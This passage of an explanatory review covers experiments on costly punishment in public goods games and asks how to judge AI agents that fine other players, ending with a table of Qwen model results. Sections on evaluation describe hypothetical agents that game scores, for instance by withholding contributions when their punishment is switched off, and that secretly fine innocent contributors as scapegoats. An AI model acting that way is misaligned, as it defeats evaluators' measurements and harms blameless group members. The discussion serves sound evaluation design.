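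More than half of the additional spending went on antisocial punishment, which rose from 0.42 to 0.93 coins per round. Salahshour and colleagues suggest that unexpectedly large fines made people feel unfairly treated and become spiteful. They did not design the experiment to test this, but members did assign more points after receiving more in the previous round, even though punishment was anonymous. If harsh fines provoke more fines, random variation in their size could start the kind of exchange that ruined earnings in the Melbourne feuds.

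The size of the effect is uncertain. Salahshour and colleagues report a clear difference between the control groups and those with the widest range (p < 0.001). In a regression across 79 groups, widening the range by one coin on either side of 3 was associated with a loss of about 1.5 coins per round, but this fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064). Two earlier experiments suggested that uncertain fines affected neither cooperation nor people's willingness to punish.

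The experiment also had no version without punishment, so it cannot directly show whether the option to punish raised or lowered earnings. But members of a group that contributed nothing and never punished would have earned 10 coins each per round. Members of the groups with the most uncertain fines earned little more than half that, and even members of the control groups, who contributed most of their coins, earned only 10.1.

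## The conditions under which punishment raises or lowers earnings

The experiments described so far each changed one or two features of the game, and their results often conflict. A fine of 3 tokens for a fee of 1 raised earnings in Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment and lowered them in Egas and Riedl's. Some researchers therefore expect punishment to raise earnings in some groups and lower them in others, and they want to know which.

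The main evidence for this position comes from an online experiment in which 7,100 people played public goods games. Alsobay and colleagues first reported it in August 2025. The published version, *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Science* with the same headline figures.

### Varying fourteen features at once

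The researchers paired each game that allowed punishment with an otherwise identical game that did not. They ran the two side by side and assigned participants to them at random, so differences between participants should not explain a consistent difference in earnings. Unlike in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, everyone saw what each of the others had contributed, whether or not they could punish.

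Thirteen other features varied from pair to pair. Games lasted between 1 and 30 rounds, and players knew the length in only some of them. Some groups could use a chat window, reward one another, see one another's earnings or find out who had punished whom. Players could contribute any amount in some games and had to give all or nothing in others. Their 20 coins started either in their own account or in the pot, from which they could withdraw them. Each coin spent on punishment took between 1 and 4 coins from the target.

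Changing one feature at a time can hide how features interact. Suppose a longer game makes punishment more profitable only if players can talk. A researcher who studies silent groups will correctly find that length makes no difference, while one who lets groups talk will correctly find that a longer game helps.

Separate experiments also can't show whether length matters more than, say, the size of the fine, because they differ in their participants, instructions and payoffs. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, has the same problem and may miss unpublished experiments that found no effect. Alsobay and colleagues cite a 2011 meta-analysis by Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange as evidence that punishment increases contributions, but argue that pooling existing studies can't establish how much each condition matters.

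Nobody could test every combination of the thirteen features. The seven yes-or-no features alone give 128 combinations, and group size, length and prices also vary. For the first wave, the researchers chose settings with a Sobol sequence, which spreads a limited number of points evenly across the possibilities. They ran each setting once with punishment and once without. A single pair is weak evidence about its own setting, since one quarrelsome group could decide the result, but researchers can use a statistical model to look for patterns across all the pairs. This wave produced 335 usable games, including 150 complete pairs.

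The second wave gave more precise results for fewer settings. The researchers drew 20 new settings at random and registered them publicly before running them. In each setting, they obtained results from 8 to 12 groups that could punish and 8 to 12 that could not.

### The average effect and how much it varied

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions without punishment | 73% | 74% |
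| Contributions with punishment | 80% | 82% |
| Normalized efficiency without punishment | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Normalized efficiency with punishment | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Estimated effect on normalized efficiency | −0.089 | −0.043 |
| 95% interval for that effect | −0.151 to −0.027 | −0.087 to 0.001 |

Punishment raised contributions and lowered average earnings in both waves, although the loss in the second wave was not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.056). In the first wave, higher contributions alone should have raised normalized efficiency by about 0.07, but efficiency fell by about 0.08. Fees and fines must therefore have lowered efficiency by about 0.15, unless punishment also changed how much players rewarded one another. The same calculation gives a reduction of about 0.12 in the second wave.

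These groups had less to gain from punishment than most laboratory groups. Without it, they contributed about twice the share that Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups did, and about three times the share that Nikiforakis and Normann's did. Even if punishment had made everyone contribute in full at no cost, it would have raised efficiency by less than 0.3. Players could chat in about half of the games, which probably explains some of their high contributions.

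The average loss also depends on which games the researchers included. They spread their settings evenly over the possible games, not in proportion to how often each kind occurs in real life. A collection with more silent groups or lower payoffs from cooperation might have had a different average.

Alsobay and colleagues sorted the first wave's settings into 20 clusters of similar games to show how much the effect varied. Allowing players to punish lowered efficiency by 44% in the worst cluster (from 0.78 to 0.44) and raised it by 43% in the best (from 0.56 to 0.80). In the second wave, which needed no clustering, the effect ranged from a 44% loss (0.72 to 0.40) to a 29% gain (0.63 to 0.81). The abstract in *Science* gives the first wave's wider range, but 29% is the better-supported figure for how much punishment can help.

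Even the narrower range probably exaggerates the differences, because the highest and lowest of 20 uncertain estimates are likely to be partly due to chance. In the first wave, only two clusters had an effect clearly different from zero, one a gain and the other a loss. The largest estimated loss was not clearly different from zero, because that cluster contained only 13 games and their results varied widely.

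Chance alone probably doesn't explain the variation. One test of this gave p = 0.048 in the second wave, and another gave p < 0.01. But Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between settings accounted for only about 37% of the variation in the second-wave estimates. If all 20 estimates were equally precise, a standard correction for chance would shrink the largest loss from 0.32 to about 0.15 and the largest gain from 0.18 to about 0.04. This rough correction suggests that we should be more confident that the effect varies than that punishment can change earnings by nearly a third.

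Some of the variation follows directly from the payoffs, because players need to contribute fewer extra coins to make up for a punishment when the multiplier is higher. If a player spends one coin to take three from another, the group breaks even with 20 extra coins at a multiplier of 1.2, but with only one at a multiplier of 5. The games included multipliers from 1 to about 14, so the same amount of punishment could greatly reduce one group's earnings and barely affect another's. As expected, groups with punishment consistently did better when the MPCR was higher.

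### Predicting what punishment will do in a new game

If the effect of punishment follows a pattern, it should be predictable from the rules of the game. Alsobay and colleagues fitted five statistical models to the first wave and used them to predict the results of the second. Given the features of the game in each new setting and the average efficiency of groups that could not punish, each model predicted the efficiency of groups that could. A manager deciding whether to let the members of an existing team fine one another would face a similar task.

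The researchers gave the same task to 53 academics and 500 laypeople. They used ordinary efficiency (earnings as a share of what full contribution would bring) because people find it easier to judge than the normalized version. In the table, R² measures how much better a set of predictions is than predicting the first-wave average every time. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than that average.

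| Source of prediction | Typical error, in percentage points | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Best model (elastic net) | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary linear regression | 5.2 | 0.38 |
| Average of the laypeople's predictions | 6.4 | 0.05 |
| Average of the academics' predictions | 6.5 | 0.02 |
| First-wave average for every setting | 6.6 | 0 |
| Assumption that punishment has no effect | 7.1 | below 0 |

The best model was an elastic net, a regression that shrinks weak effects towards zero, and it included interactions between each pair of features. By contrast, subtracting the average first-wave loss from what groups earned without punishment gave an error of 6.8 points, only slightly better than assuming that punishment had no effect. This supports the view that a general answer, even a correct one, is of little use for judging a particular group.

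The test had only 20 settings, so the model's advantage over people is less certain than it appears in the table. The 95% interval for its advantage over the academics runs from −0.10 to 3.71 percentage points, which just includes zero. The interval for its advantage over the laypeople runs from 0.03 to 3.86.

The score of 0.53 may also be optimistic, because it belongs to whichever of the five models did best on the new games. In cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on first-wave games left out of its training, a small neural network narrowly did best, so someone choosing a model before seeing the second-wave results could easily have picked it. Its error on the new games was 5.8 points, equivalent to an R² of only about 0.23.

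The comparison was also a limited test of what experts know about punishment. The researchers recruited only six of the 53 academics specifically because they had published papers on public goods games. The academics were not paid for accuracy and typically spent about half a minute on each prediction, whereas the model, an elastic net, had learned from 150 pairs of games played on the same platform. None of the 553 forecasters beat the model, but the best layperson almost tied with it.

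According to the summary in *Science*, the model predicts "whether punishment would help or harm welfare", but the scores in the table measure how close each prediction came to the group's actual efficiency. A model can score well and still get the direction of a small effect wrong, and a group deciding whether to allow punishment most needs to know the direction.

### Why communication matters most

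To find out which features the elastic net relied on, the researchers shuffled one feature at a time among the 20 new settings and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. For example, they gave it the wrong information about which groups could chat. They had not registered this analysis in advance, unlike the comparison with human forecasters.

| Feature | Increase in error when shuffled | Effect on efficiency with punishment |
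|---|---|---|
| Communication | 60% | Higher when players could chat |
| Coins start in the pot or in private accounts | 18% | Depended on whether players could contribute part of their coins |
| Any contribution or all-or-nothing | Between 11.5% and 18% | Depended on where the coins started |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% | Longer games helped only when players could chat |
| Seeing others' earnings | Between 4.6% and 11.5% | Reduced the benefit of longer games with chat |
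| Rewards | 4.6% | Higher when players could reward one another |
| Ratio of fine to fee | About 0 | No clear effect |

Shuffling the data on who could talk raised the model's typical error from 4.5 to about 7.2 percentage points, which is worse than predicting the same efficiency for every setting. Communication ranked first in all five models, though the order of the other features varied.

This ranking doesn't prove that communication makes punishment raise earnings. The models predicted earnings when punishment was available, and talking can raise earnings whether or not anyone can punish. The models accounted for earnings without punishment, but in the first wave that figure came from a single group in each setting. A figure that noisy can't fully capture the general benefit of talking, so the models may have counted some of that benefit as an effect on punishment.

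A more direct test is to let some groups communicate, some punish, some do both and some do neither. Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002), in *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, ran this test with students at Brown University. Groups of four played ten rounds with an MPCR of 0.4, and taking a dollar from another member cost 25 cents. Of the groups that could communicate, some talked face to face for five minutes before the first round, some used an anonymous chat room, and others could only exchange proposed contribution amounts.

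Punishment on its own raised contributions but not earnings. Talking, either face to face or in a chat room, raised both by more than punishment did, while exchanging numbers had almost no effect. When groups could already talk, adding punishment left their earnings about the same. It significantly raised contributions in the chat-room groups, but the fees and fines offset the gain.

In this experiment, groups that could talk earned about as much with fines as without them. But each version that allowed conversation had only 8 to 12 groups, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Ten rounds may also have been too few to show a gain, since the online experiment suggests that groups that can talk benefit more from punishment in longer games.

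Discussion might improve punishment by helping members agree on who deserves it. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that this could reduce arbitrary and retaliatory fines and keep several members from fining the same free-rider. Bochet and colleagues had also expected communication to reduce the money wasted on fining cooperators, but it did not appear to. About 20% of what their participants spent on punishment went on people who had contributed more than average.

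They had also expected communication to let members threaten fines without having to impose them. But in the face-to-face groups, the experimenters listened in to enforce a ban on threats and side payments. If the ban covered threats to fine, it removed one of the main ways talking could have made punishment cheaper.

An earlier experiment was more favourable to combining communication with sanctions. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared communication alone, sanctions alone, and a single discussion followed by repeated chances to sanction. Participants shared a common-pool resource, like a fishery, where what one person takes is no longer available to the others. According to Bochet and colleagues, groups came closest to full efficiency when they could talk face to face and sanction one another.

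The games differed in ways that could explain the disagreement. In a public goods game, everyone should contribute everything, but users of a fishery have to agree on how much to catch. Sanctions may be more useful for enforcing a specific quota. The resource game also ended after a randomly chosen round, so nobody could plan to take more in a known last round, whereas students in the Brown experiment knew they would play ten rounds.

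People often keep agreements that nobody can enforce. Bochet and colleagues cite Sally's review of 37 experiments, which found that face-to-face discussion frequently led people to contribute everything they had. In such groups, punishment cannot raise earnings and may lower them.

### Game length, starting points and rewards

Alsobay and colleagues suggest that longer games help groups with chat because members can agree on a norm early and then seldom need to enforce it. But their finding that length helps only these groups doesn't fit the laboratory evidence well. Groups without chat gained from punishment over fifty rounds in Nottingham, as did groups without chat in Melbourne over thirty rounds when members could not retaliate.

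The online experiment had little data on silent groups that played many rounds. If settings were evenly spread, about 25 of the 150 complete pairs in the first wave combined silence with more than 20 rounds. The laboratory groups also contributed very little without punishment, so they had more to gain from a credible threat of it. It therefore seems too early to conclude that punishment can't raise earnings in silent groups, however long they last.

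Longer games with chat helped less when players could see what everyone had earned. Players may have lost interest in paying for punishment when they saw free-riders, or people who never punished, earning more than they did. They may also have found it easier to work out who had punished them and retaliate. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Where the coins started made a surprisingly large difference to how well punishment worked, even though players could reach the same outcomes either way. When the coins started in the pot, punishment worked better if players could withdraw some of them and worse if they had to withdraw all or none. Showing players one another's earnings reduced the advantage and increased the disadvantage. An effect that depends on three features together is hard to establish from 150 pairs, so this finding should be replicated before anyone designs a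 group around it.

Groups that could punish also did better when players could reward one another. Some of this benefit may have come from the rewards themselves, since in some games a reward was worth up to 1.5 times what it cost. The researchers excluded one game in which 15 players agreed in the chat to spend all their coins on rewarding one another every round. That game's efficiency score was 27, on a scale where full contribution without rewards scores 1.

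### Why the size of the fine seemed not to matter

The ratio of fine to fee contributed less to the model's predictions than any other feature. This is surprising, because in Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment punishment lowered normalized efficiency by 0.04 when the fine was 1 and raised it by 0.44 when the fine was 4. Groups in Sydney also earned more with severe fines than with standard ones.

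Much of the difference may come from how well groups cooperated without punishment. Nikiforakis and Normann's groups contributed only 23% of their tokens without it, so a stronger deterrent could raise contributions a lot. Even with a fine of 4, their efficiency reached only 0.67, below the 0.71 that the online groups averaged without punishment in the first wave. Where most people already contribute, a larger fine has fewer free-riders to deter.

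A large fine could also hurt in some games, as it did in Egas and Riedl's, and help in others, with little effect on average. The elastic net should be able to detect such a pattern because it includes pairs of features. But it had to estimate roughly a hundred effects from 150 pairs of games, and it shrinks weak effects towards zero. If it missed a real effect of the fine, shuffling the fines would not have changed its predictions. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the price of punishment may matter less than the setting in which people use it, but they accept that their model may have learned accidental patterns in the first wave.

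For a group whose members can't talk and that has many free-riders, the experiments that changed the fine directly are better evidence, and they suggest that the size of the fine can matter a lot. The online result is more relevant to comparing very different groups, where knowing whether members can talk is more informative than knowing what a fine costs.

### Which groups the results cover

Most participants came from Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. They lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, spoke fluent English and had completed more than 50 earlier tasks. The effect of the same punishment game varied greatly between cities in the 16-city experiment, so the ranking of features might be different elsewhere. Alsobay and colleagues expect both their model and human experts to predict less accurately if the participants varied as well as the game.

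The stakes were also very low. Players earned one dollar for every 300 coins, so a round's 20 coins were worth less than 7 cents, while the fixed payment for playing the round was 10 cents. Losing three coins cost a free-rider one cent. People may fine one another more freely when so little is at stake, or care less about being fined. Each token in the Melbourne experiment was worth more than ten times as much as one of these coins.

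The fourteen features also leave out several conditions that changed the result in earlier experiments. Players always saw correct contributions, so the experiment didn't test what happens when groups punish based on faulty records. Players also couldn't answer a fine with another in the same round, as members of the feuding groups in Melbourne could. No game lasted more than 30 rounds, so the results can't show whether silent groups would have recovered their losses by round 50.

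In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), co-author Abdullah Almaatouq warns of a large gap between these games and settings such as vaccination or recycling. He advises policymakers to run the same kind of experiment in the setting they care about before introducing punishment there.

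## Should an AI agent's punishment be judged by its effects or by its targets?

Suppose an AI agent fines free-riders in the same way in two groups, and the fines leave one group richer and the other poorer. Alsobay and colleagues' results suggest that this could easily happen. The agent enforced well in the first group and badly in the second under the welfare criterion, but equally well in both under the target criterion. Philosophers and economists have argued about a similar choice for courts and prisons for over two centuries, and most of their arguments also apply to AI agents.

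### Judging by earnings

The argument for the welfare criterion is that people enforce norms to sustain cooperation, and they value cooperation for what it yields. By this argument, enforcement that leaves everyone poorer than they would have been without it has failed, even if its targets deserved to be punished.

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, argued in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) that all punishment is an evil, acceptable only if it promises to prevent a greater one. He therefore ruled out punishment that is groundless (there was no harm to prevent), inefficacious (it can't prevent the harm), unprofitable (it does more harm than it prevents) or needless (something less harmful would work).

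The experiments include examples of each. A fine on someone who contributed everything is groundless. Fines in Muscat were inefficacious, and the fines of 3 units in Egas and Riedl's experiment were unprofitable. Fines in the Brown University experiment were probably needless, since conversation worked better. Judging punishment by its targets rules out only the groundless fines.

Bentham also counted more harms from punishment than experimenters do. He included the frustration of people who obey only because of the threat, the fear of offenders who expect punishment, the suffering of those punished, and the distress of people close to them. Group earnings include the fine and the 0.6 tokens that a reluctant contributor loses on each token contributed, but not fear or distress. A group that includes people could therefore lose more from punishment than its earnings show.

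The economist Gary Becker turned this kind of reasoning into a formula. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, set out to find the amount of enforcement that minimises society's total loss:

L = D(O) + K(p, O) + b·p·f·O

O is the number of offences, and D is the harm they do minus what offenders gain from them. K is the cost of catching and convicting offenders (Becker's own symbol is C), p is the share of offences that lead to punishment, and f is what a punishment costs the offender. Multiplying f by b gives the punishment's cost to society. The factor b is about 0 for a fine paid to the state, because others receive what the offender loses, and more than 1 for prison, because society also has to pay for guards.

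Becker's formula fits the common public goods game if each token that a member withholds counts as an offence. Withholding a token costs the others 1.2 tokens and saves the free-rider 0.6, for a net loss of 0.6. Detection is free, because everyone sees the contributions. A punishment point costs the target 3 tokens and the punisher 1, so b is 4/3. With total contributions of C and P points assigned, the loss is 0.6·(80 − C) + 4·P. This is exactly the gap between the group's earnings and the 128 tokens it could have earned, so minimising Becker's loss in this game is equivalent to maximising net efficiency.

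Becker concluded that society should usually tolerate some offences. If deterrence were the only aim, the state could convict nearly every offender and punish them heavily, but the cost could exceed the benefit. He made the same objection to making the punishment fit the crime. An agent that fined every free-rider in proportion to the tokens withheld would satisfy the target criterion but could waste many tokens. For instance, fining a member who gave 18 tokens destroys at least 4 tokens, while any increase in that member's giving can gain the group at most 1.2 tokens a round.

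### Judging by targets

An agent chooses whom to fine and how heavily, but not whether the target then contributes more, gives up or takes revenge. If we should judge agents only by what they choose, we should judge their punishment by its targets. For example, it seems odd to count the retaliation in the Melbourne feud against the member who had punished a lapse.

But an agent can often predict effects it can't control. If it has watched a member answer every fine with a larger one, it knows roughly what another fine will lead to. So this argument is a good reason to judge agents by the effects they could have expected rather than the actual effects, but not much of a reason to ignore effects altogether.

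The argument about innocent targets is harder to answer. As the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) presents it, if punishment is right whenever it achieves certain good results, and punishing an innocent person could achieve them, then doing so could be right. The argument concludes that because punishing an innocent person isn't right, the theory that good results justify punishment must be false. The usual example is a sheriff who can stop a lynch mob by framing an innocent person for a crime.

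The same can happen in a public goods game. Suppose Ann contributes 20 tokens a round, while Bob and Carl contribute 8 each and retaliate against anyone who fines them. An agent spends three punishment points on Ann, who never retaliates, and makes sure the others see it. Frightened, Bob and Carl each contribute 4 more tokens a round. The group loses 12 tokens to the punishment and gains 4.8 a round, so it is ahead after three rounds and 36 tokens ahead after ten. Judged only by earnings, this is good enforcement, and better than fining Bob and Carl, who actually held back.

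Utilitarians often reply that framing people backfires. *Utilitarianism and Justice*, a set of University of Maryland lecture notes, gives the reply that it may weaken respect for the law, including the sheriff's own. The notes also give the standard answer to this reply, which is to imagine that nobody ever finds out.

In *Hard labor in the lab*, economists Rizzolli and Tremewan explain that punishing the innocent weakens deterrence because it makes obeying the law less rewarding. In the common game, each token that contributors expect to lose to fines cancels the deterrent effect of one that free-riders expect to lose. An agent that cares only about earnings therefore has some reason to avoid punishing contributors.

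That reason is stronger in some settings than in others. Rizzolli and Tremewan cite two experiments in which wrongful punishment weakened deterrence more than letting the guilty off did, and a public goods experiment in which both weakened it equally. In their own experiment, participants could steal from one another and risked either a fine or a tedious computer task. The fewest people stole when the penalty was the task and the procedure allowed more wrongful convictions in order to catch more thieves. The total amount stolen hardly differed between versions, so this is a weak argument for convicting innocent people, but it shows that aiming for deterrence won't reliably protect them.

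McCloskey (1965), in *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*, argued that utilitarianism leads to punishments most people would find unjust, and that following utilitarian rules doesn't avoid this. He thought that good results matter, but that we have to know which punishments are just before we can know which are permissible.

This objection may be weaker when an AI agent fines another program a few tokens. Much of the objection's force comes from cases where an innocent person goes to prison or dies, and a small fine on a program isn't obviously unjust in the same way. The objection matters more if the tokens belong to somebody, as they would if each agent were trading or sharing computing time on a person's behalf.

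### The same fine under both criteria

In the common game, an agent that has contributed 10 tokens might assign three punishment points to a member who contributed 4, which destroys 12 tokens. If the target then contributes 5 more tokens in every remaining round, the group earns 3 more tokens a round and breaks even after four rounds.

The table shows what each member gains or loses from the fine, depending on how many rounds remain.

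| | Three rounds left | Ten rounds left |
|---|---|---|
| Target | −18 | −39 |
| Punishing agent | +3 | +17 |
| Each of the other two members | +6 | +20 |
| Whole group | −3 | +18 |

The same fine fails the welfare criterion with three rounds left and passes it with ten. It meets the target criterion either way.

Now suppose the target had contributed 10 tokens, as much as the agent, and raises its contribution to 15 after the fine. Every figure in the table stays the same, but the punishment is now antisocial and fails the target criterion. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to know what the target contributed before the fine, which can't be worked out from the change in earnings.

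The argument for the welfare criterion was about enforcement that leaves everyone poorer, so it doesn't cover every case in the table. With three rounds left, the group's total falls, but only the target is worse off. To call this a failure, we have to accept that the target's 18 tokens count as much as anyone else's.

Becker counts what offenders gain and lose. Some people would leave out a free-rider's losses, on the grounds that the free-rider was living off the others. The fine would then count as a gain of 15 tokens even with three rounds left. But leaving out those losses requires deciding who the offenders are, which brings the question of targets back into a test that was supposed to avoid it.

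An agent working for a single owner might count only the owner's earnings. It would punish with three rounds left, because its owner would end up 3 tokens ahead. Owners and groups can therefore disagree about whether an agent enforces well, and a developer has to decide which of them the agent serves.

### Single fines and standing policies

So far the example has treated the fine as a separate event and left out the threat it supports. In *An Approach to the Problems of Punishment*, Benn distinguishes justifying punishment as an institution from justifying a particular decision to punish. The same distinction applies to an agent's general policy and its individual fines.

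An experiment in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* (Fudenberg and Pathak, 2010) separates the two unusually well. In it, 132 participants from Boston-area universities played the common game in groups of four that changed every round. In one version, participants learned after each round how many points they had received. In the other, they learned only their total, after ten rounds. Most participants then played ten more rounds under the same rules.

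When the results stayed hidden, a fine couldn't change what its target did in the rest of the ten rounds, because the target didn't know about it. Judged individually over those rounds, each of these fines was a loss of 4 tokens.

Yet participants contributed about 62% of their tokens when punishment was hidden, compared with about 41% when they saw it each round. Fudenberg and Pathak suggest that people expected free-riders to be fined, and that expectation was correct. When punishment was hidden, someone who contributed 10 tokens less than the others' average received about 2.2 more punishment points and so lost 6.6 tokens, more than the 6 tokens they saved by withholding the 10.

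Cooperation seems to have survived when people couldn't see the punishment, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that hiding fines improves cooperation. Only two sessions used the version with immediate results, and one of them took place on a day when contributions were low in both versions.

The experiment also had no version without punishment, so it can't show that the threat raised net earnings. Average earnings with hidden punishment were about 22.3 tokens a round. Fehr and Gächter's reshuffled groups contributed 3.7 tokens without punishment, which gives earnings of 22.2. The comparison is rough because it uses different groups of students, but it suggests that the threat did not raise net earnings.

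Depending on the session, between 85% and 98% of the hidden punishment went to people who had contributed less than the others' average. Most of these fines therefore look good under the target criterion, but under the welfare criterion they look bad individually and perhaps neutral as a policy.

The welfare criterion makes more sense for policies than for single fines, since judging each fine separately leaves out the effect of the threat of being fined. Policies are also easier to study in software than in people. An evaluator can put the same model, with the same instructions, through the same situation hundreds of times and count how often it punishes.

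Judging policies doesn't get rid of the scapegoat problem, though. The philosopher John Rawls thought a practice could be justified by its results while its rules allowed people to punish only the guilty. Gardner (2008), in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*, explains that such rules can reduce uncertainty and insecurity, even if some of them look wasteful on their own. An agent might follow the rule "never fine anyone who contributed as much as you did" because groups do better with predictable enforcers.

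But a policy can have exceptions. "Never fine contributors, except when it's secret and it pays" may earn more than the simple rule. Supporters of Rawls's approach can reply that agents would misjudge when the exception applied, or that other members would learn about it. They may be right in most groups, but their reply makes the protection of contributors depend on how well the agent keeps secrets.

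### Finding out what one agent changed

To judge a single agent, we need to know what the group would have earned if that agent alone had not punished. With software, an evaluator can rerun the same group from the same point with that agent's punishment switched off.

One pair of runs isn't enough, because language models can respond differently to the same situation. Suppose an agent's punishment raises group earnings by an average of 18 tokens, while the total varies by chance with a standard deviation of 40 tokens. The evaluator would need nearly 80 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level.

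The result also depends on what the other members know. If the evaluator tells everyone that the agent can no longer punish, both the fines and the threat of them disappear, so the test measures the whole policy. If the evaluator secretly discards the fines, the others may keep contributing because they still expect to be fined, so the test measures only the fines that the agent delivers. In Fudenberg and Pathak's experiment, secretly discarding the hidden fines would have made each ten-round group of results look better, although the threat of fines may have helped keep people contributing.

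Scoring an agent by what changes when it is switched off can also give it too little credit when several agents enforce the same norm. Suppose two agents punish free-riders, either one alone would deter free riding, and the group earns 24 tokens more than it would with neither. Switching off just one of them changes nothing, so each scores zero. One solution is the Shapley value, which adds the agents in every possible order and averages what each contributes. Here it gives each agent 12 tokens. Calculating it requires a separate test for every combination of agents, or 16 versions for a group of four, each with many runs.

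When evaluators compare a group's results with an agent's punishment switched on and off, they also blame the agent for any retaliation its punishment provoked from other members. This is reasonable for deciding whether to put the agent in that group but less so for judging whether the agent behaved badly, so evaluators should say which question they are asking.

### Choosing the horizon and the partners

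An agent's score can depend heavily on its partners. If targets in the 16-city data kept up their average response to a fine from a higher contributor, and nobody else reacted, a three-point fine would break even after about four rounds in Boston and eighteen in Muscat. A developer who tested an agent for ten rounds with partners like the Boston students could report a sizable gain, while one who used partners like those in Muscat would report a loss.

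An agent that enforces well in a lasting team may enforce poorly among strangers who meet three times, so no single score can describe it as a good or bad enforcer everywhere. This variation isn't a fault in the welfare criterion if the test resembles the group in which the agent will work. Evaluators should choose the time horizon and partners before seeing any results, and report results for several horizons if they don't know how long the group will last.

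The target criterion has an advantage here because an evaluator can apply it to one round without predicting the future. The result still depends partly on the agent's partners. If they all contribute fully, the agent has nobody it can properly fine, so its record may be clean only because it never had to choose between a free-rider and a convenient scapegoat.

### How an agent could game each score

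Developers may train agents to score well, so it matters what behaviour a score rewards. An easy mistake would be to compare contributions before and after a fine, because an agent could then fine the lowest contributor every round and get credit for improvements that would have happened anyway. Comparing how the group does with and without the agent's punishment excludes those improvements from the score.

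But an agent could also cheat in that comparison by contributing less when it notices that it can't punish, which would make the group without punishment look poorer. The evaluator could prevent this by secretly discarding the agent's fines, but the threat of punishment would remain, so the comparison would measure only part of the policy. The evaluator could instead fix the agent's contributions in both versions, although that would no longer test its normal behaviour.

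Even without cheating, an agent trained on group earnings has a reason to fine the member who gives in most easily, who may not be the one who contributes least. Fining a member who contributes 12 tokens and gives in at the first fine is more profitable for the group than fining one who contributes nothing and retaliates.

The target criterion is even easier to satisfy without doing any good. An agent can meet it by never punishing anyone. The criterion also doesn't specify how large a fine should be, so an agent that contributes all 20 tokens can fine a member who contributed 19 as heavily as the rules allow without the fine counting as antisocial. Assigning that member ten punishment points would destroy 40 tokens, although contributing the twentieth token would have added only 0.6 to the group's earnings.

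### Combining the two

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart thought that what punishment is for and who may be punished were separate questions. As Gardner describes his view, the purpose is to reduce future wrongdoing, and the suffering of the guilty always counts against punishing them. On the second question, Hart thought the state should normally punish only people who broke the law when they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey it.

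His reason was freedom. If only offenders are punished, people can avoid punishment by keeping the law, and can plan their lives accordingly. The same reason applies in a group with an AI enforcer. A member who knows that contributing protects it from fines can decide what to do, but a member who might be fined as a useful scapegoat can't protect itself.

For an AI agent, Hart's distinction suggests a standard with two conditions. The agent's punishment policy should raise the group's net earnings over a stated horizon, and its fines should fall only on members who broke the cooperative norm. In a mixed theory like Hart's, each condition is necessary but not sufficient, according to course notes from Pomona College. A policy of fines like the one on the member who gave 4 tokens in the example passes if groups typically have ten rounds left, but not if they have three. Fining the member who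 gave 10 fails the second condition even though the group gains 18 tokens.

This standard handles the obvious bad cases under each criterion and seems better than using either one alone, but it leaves much undecided. Hart treated the protection of the innocent as a strong but not absolute constraint, so an enforcer could break it for a large enough benefit. He didn't say how large the benefit must be, so if fining one contributor would save a group from losing 1,000 tokens, an agent couldn't use the standard to decide whether to impose the fine.

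Treating the constraint as absolute creates a different problem when records are unreliable. If most apparent free-riders in a group actually contributed, even a careful agent will fine innocent members, so only an agent that never punishes can be sure of satisfying it. A more workable rule would allow punishment only when the evidence makes free riding very likely. Someone then has to set the threshold, and a high one may leave too few fines to deter anyone.

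The agent also needs to know what counts as breaking the norm. Fu and Putterman found that the answer can depend on whether a target is compared with the punisher or with the group average. Hart's concern with fair opportunity also applies here, because a member that contributed nothing because its message got lost looks exactly like a free-rider in the contribution record. The agent would have to ask, or wait to see whether it happened again.

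Hart holds that the only reason to punish someone is to prevent future wrongs. Their guilt removes an objection to punishing them but is never itself a reason to do it. Gardner's main criticism is that this leaves out something essential, because punishing someone means making them suffer for what they did. He thinks guilt is itself some reason to punish, perhaps enough to justify minor punishments that bring no further benefit.

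In the public goods game, this matters in the last round. An agent that punishes only to increase earnings should stop then. If the others know this, the textbook argument begins to apply that the threat fails in the last round, then in the round before it, and so on back to the first. An agent that treated free riding as a reason to punish would keep the threat credible, as people in the experiments often do. An agent that doesn't believe anyone deserves to suffer could also keep it credible by committing to a punishment policy at the start, provided the others believe the commitment.

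Gardner is cautious about how much guilt can justify. He sees most promise in the idea that punishment expresses condemnation, but he points out that people can usually condemn someone in words, so hurting them needs further reasons. An AI agent can send a message with almost no resources. However, in the forty-round experiment that compared fines with disapproval, earnings rose over time only in the groups that could fine, so an agent that only expressed disapproval might save the cost of punishing but lose the cooperation.

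## What punishment by language-model agents does to group earnings

Only a few experiments have let language-model agents fine one another, and most report contributions in more detail than earnings. The one that compares the same game with and without punishment doesn't report earnings, but the game's earnings formula implies a minimum loss in the last round.

### Small models in the standard game

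Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran the common four-player game with Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. The models had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Four copies of the same model played ten rounds. In one version, they could punish anonymously, paying the usual fee of 1 token to fine another player 3.

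The fourth column of the table is calculated from the change in contributions. The last column shows how many more punishment points an agent received for each extra token it contributed, so a positive number means high contributors were the main targets.

| Parameters (billions) | Final-round contribution without punishment | Final-round contribution with punishment | Change in earnings per member, before fees and fines | Extra points received per extra token contributed |
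|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.15 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −1.32 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −1.39 | −0.01 |
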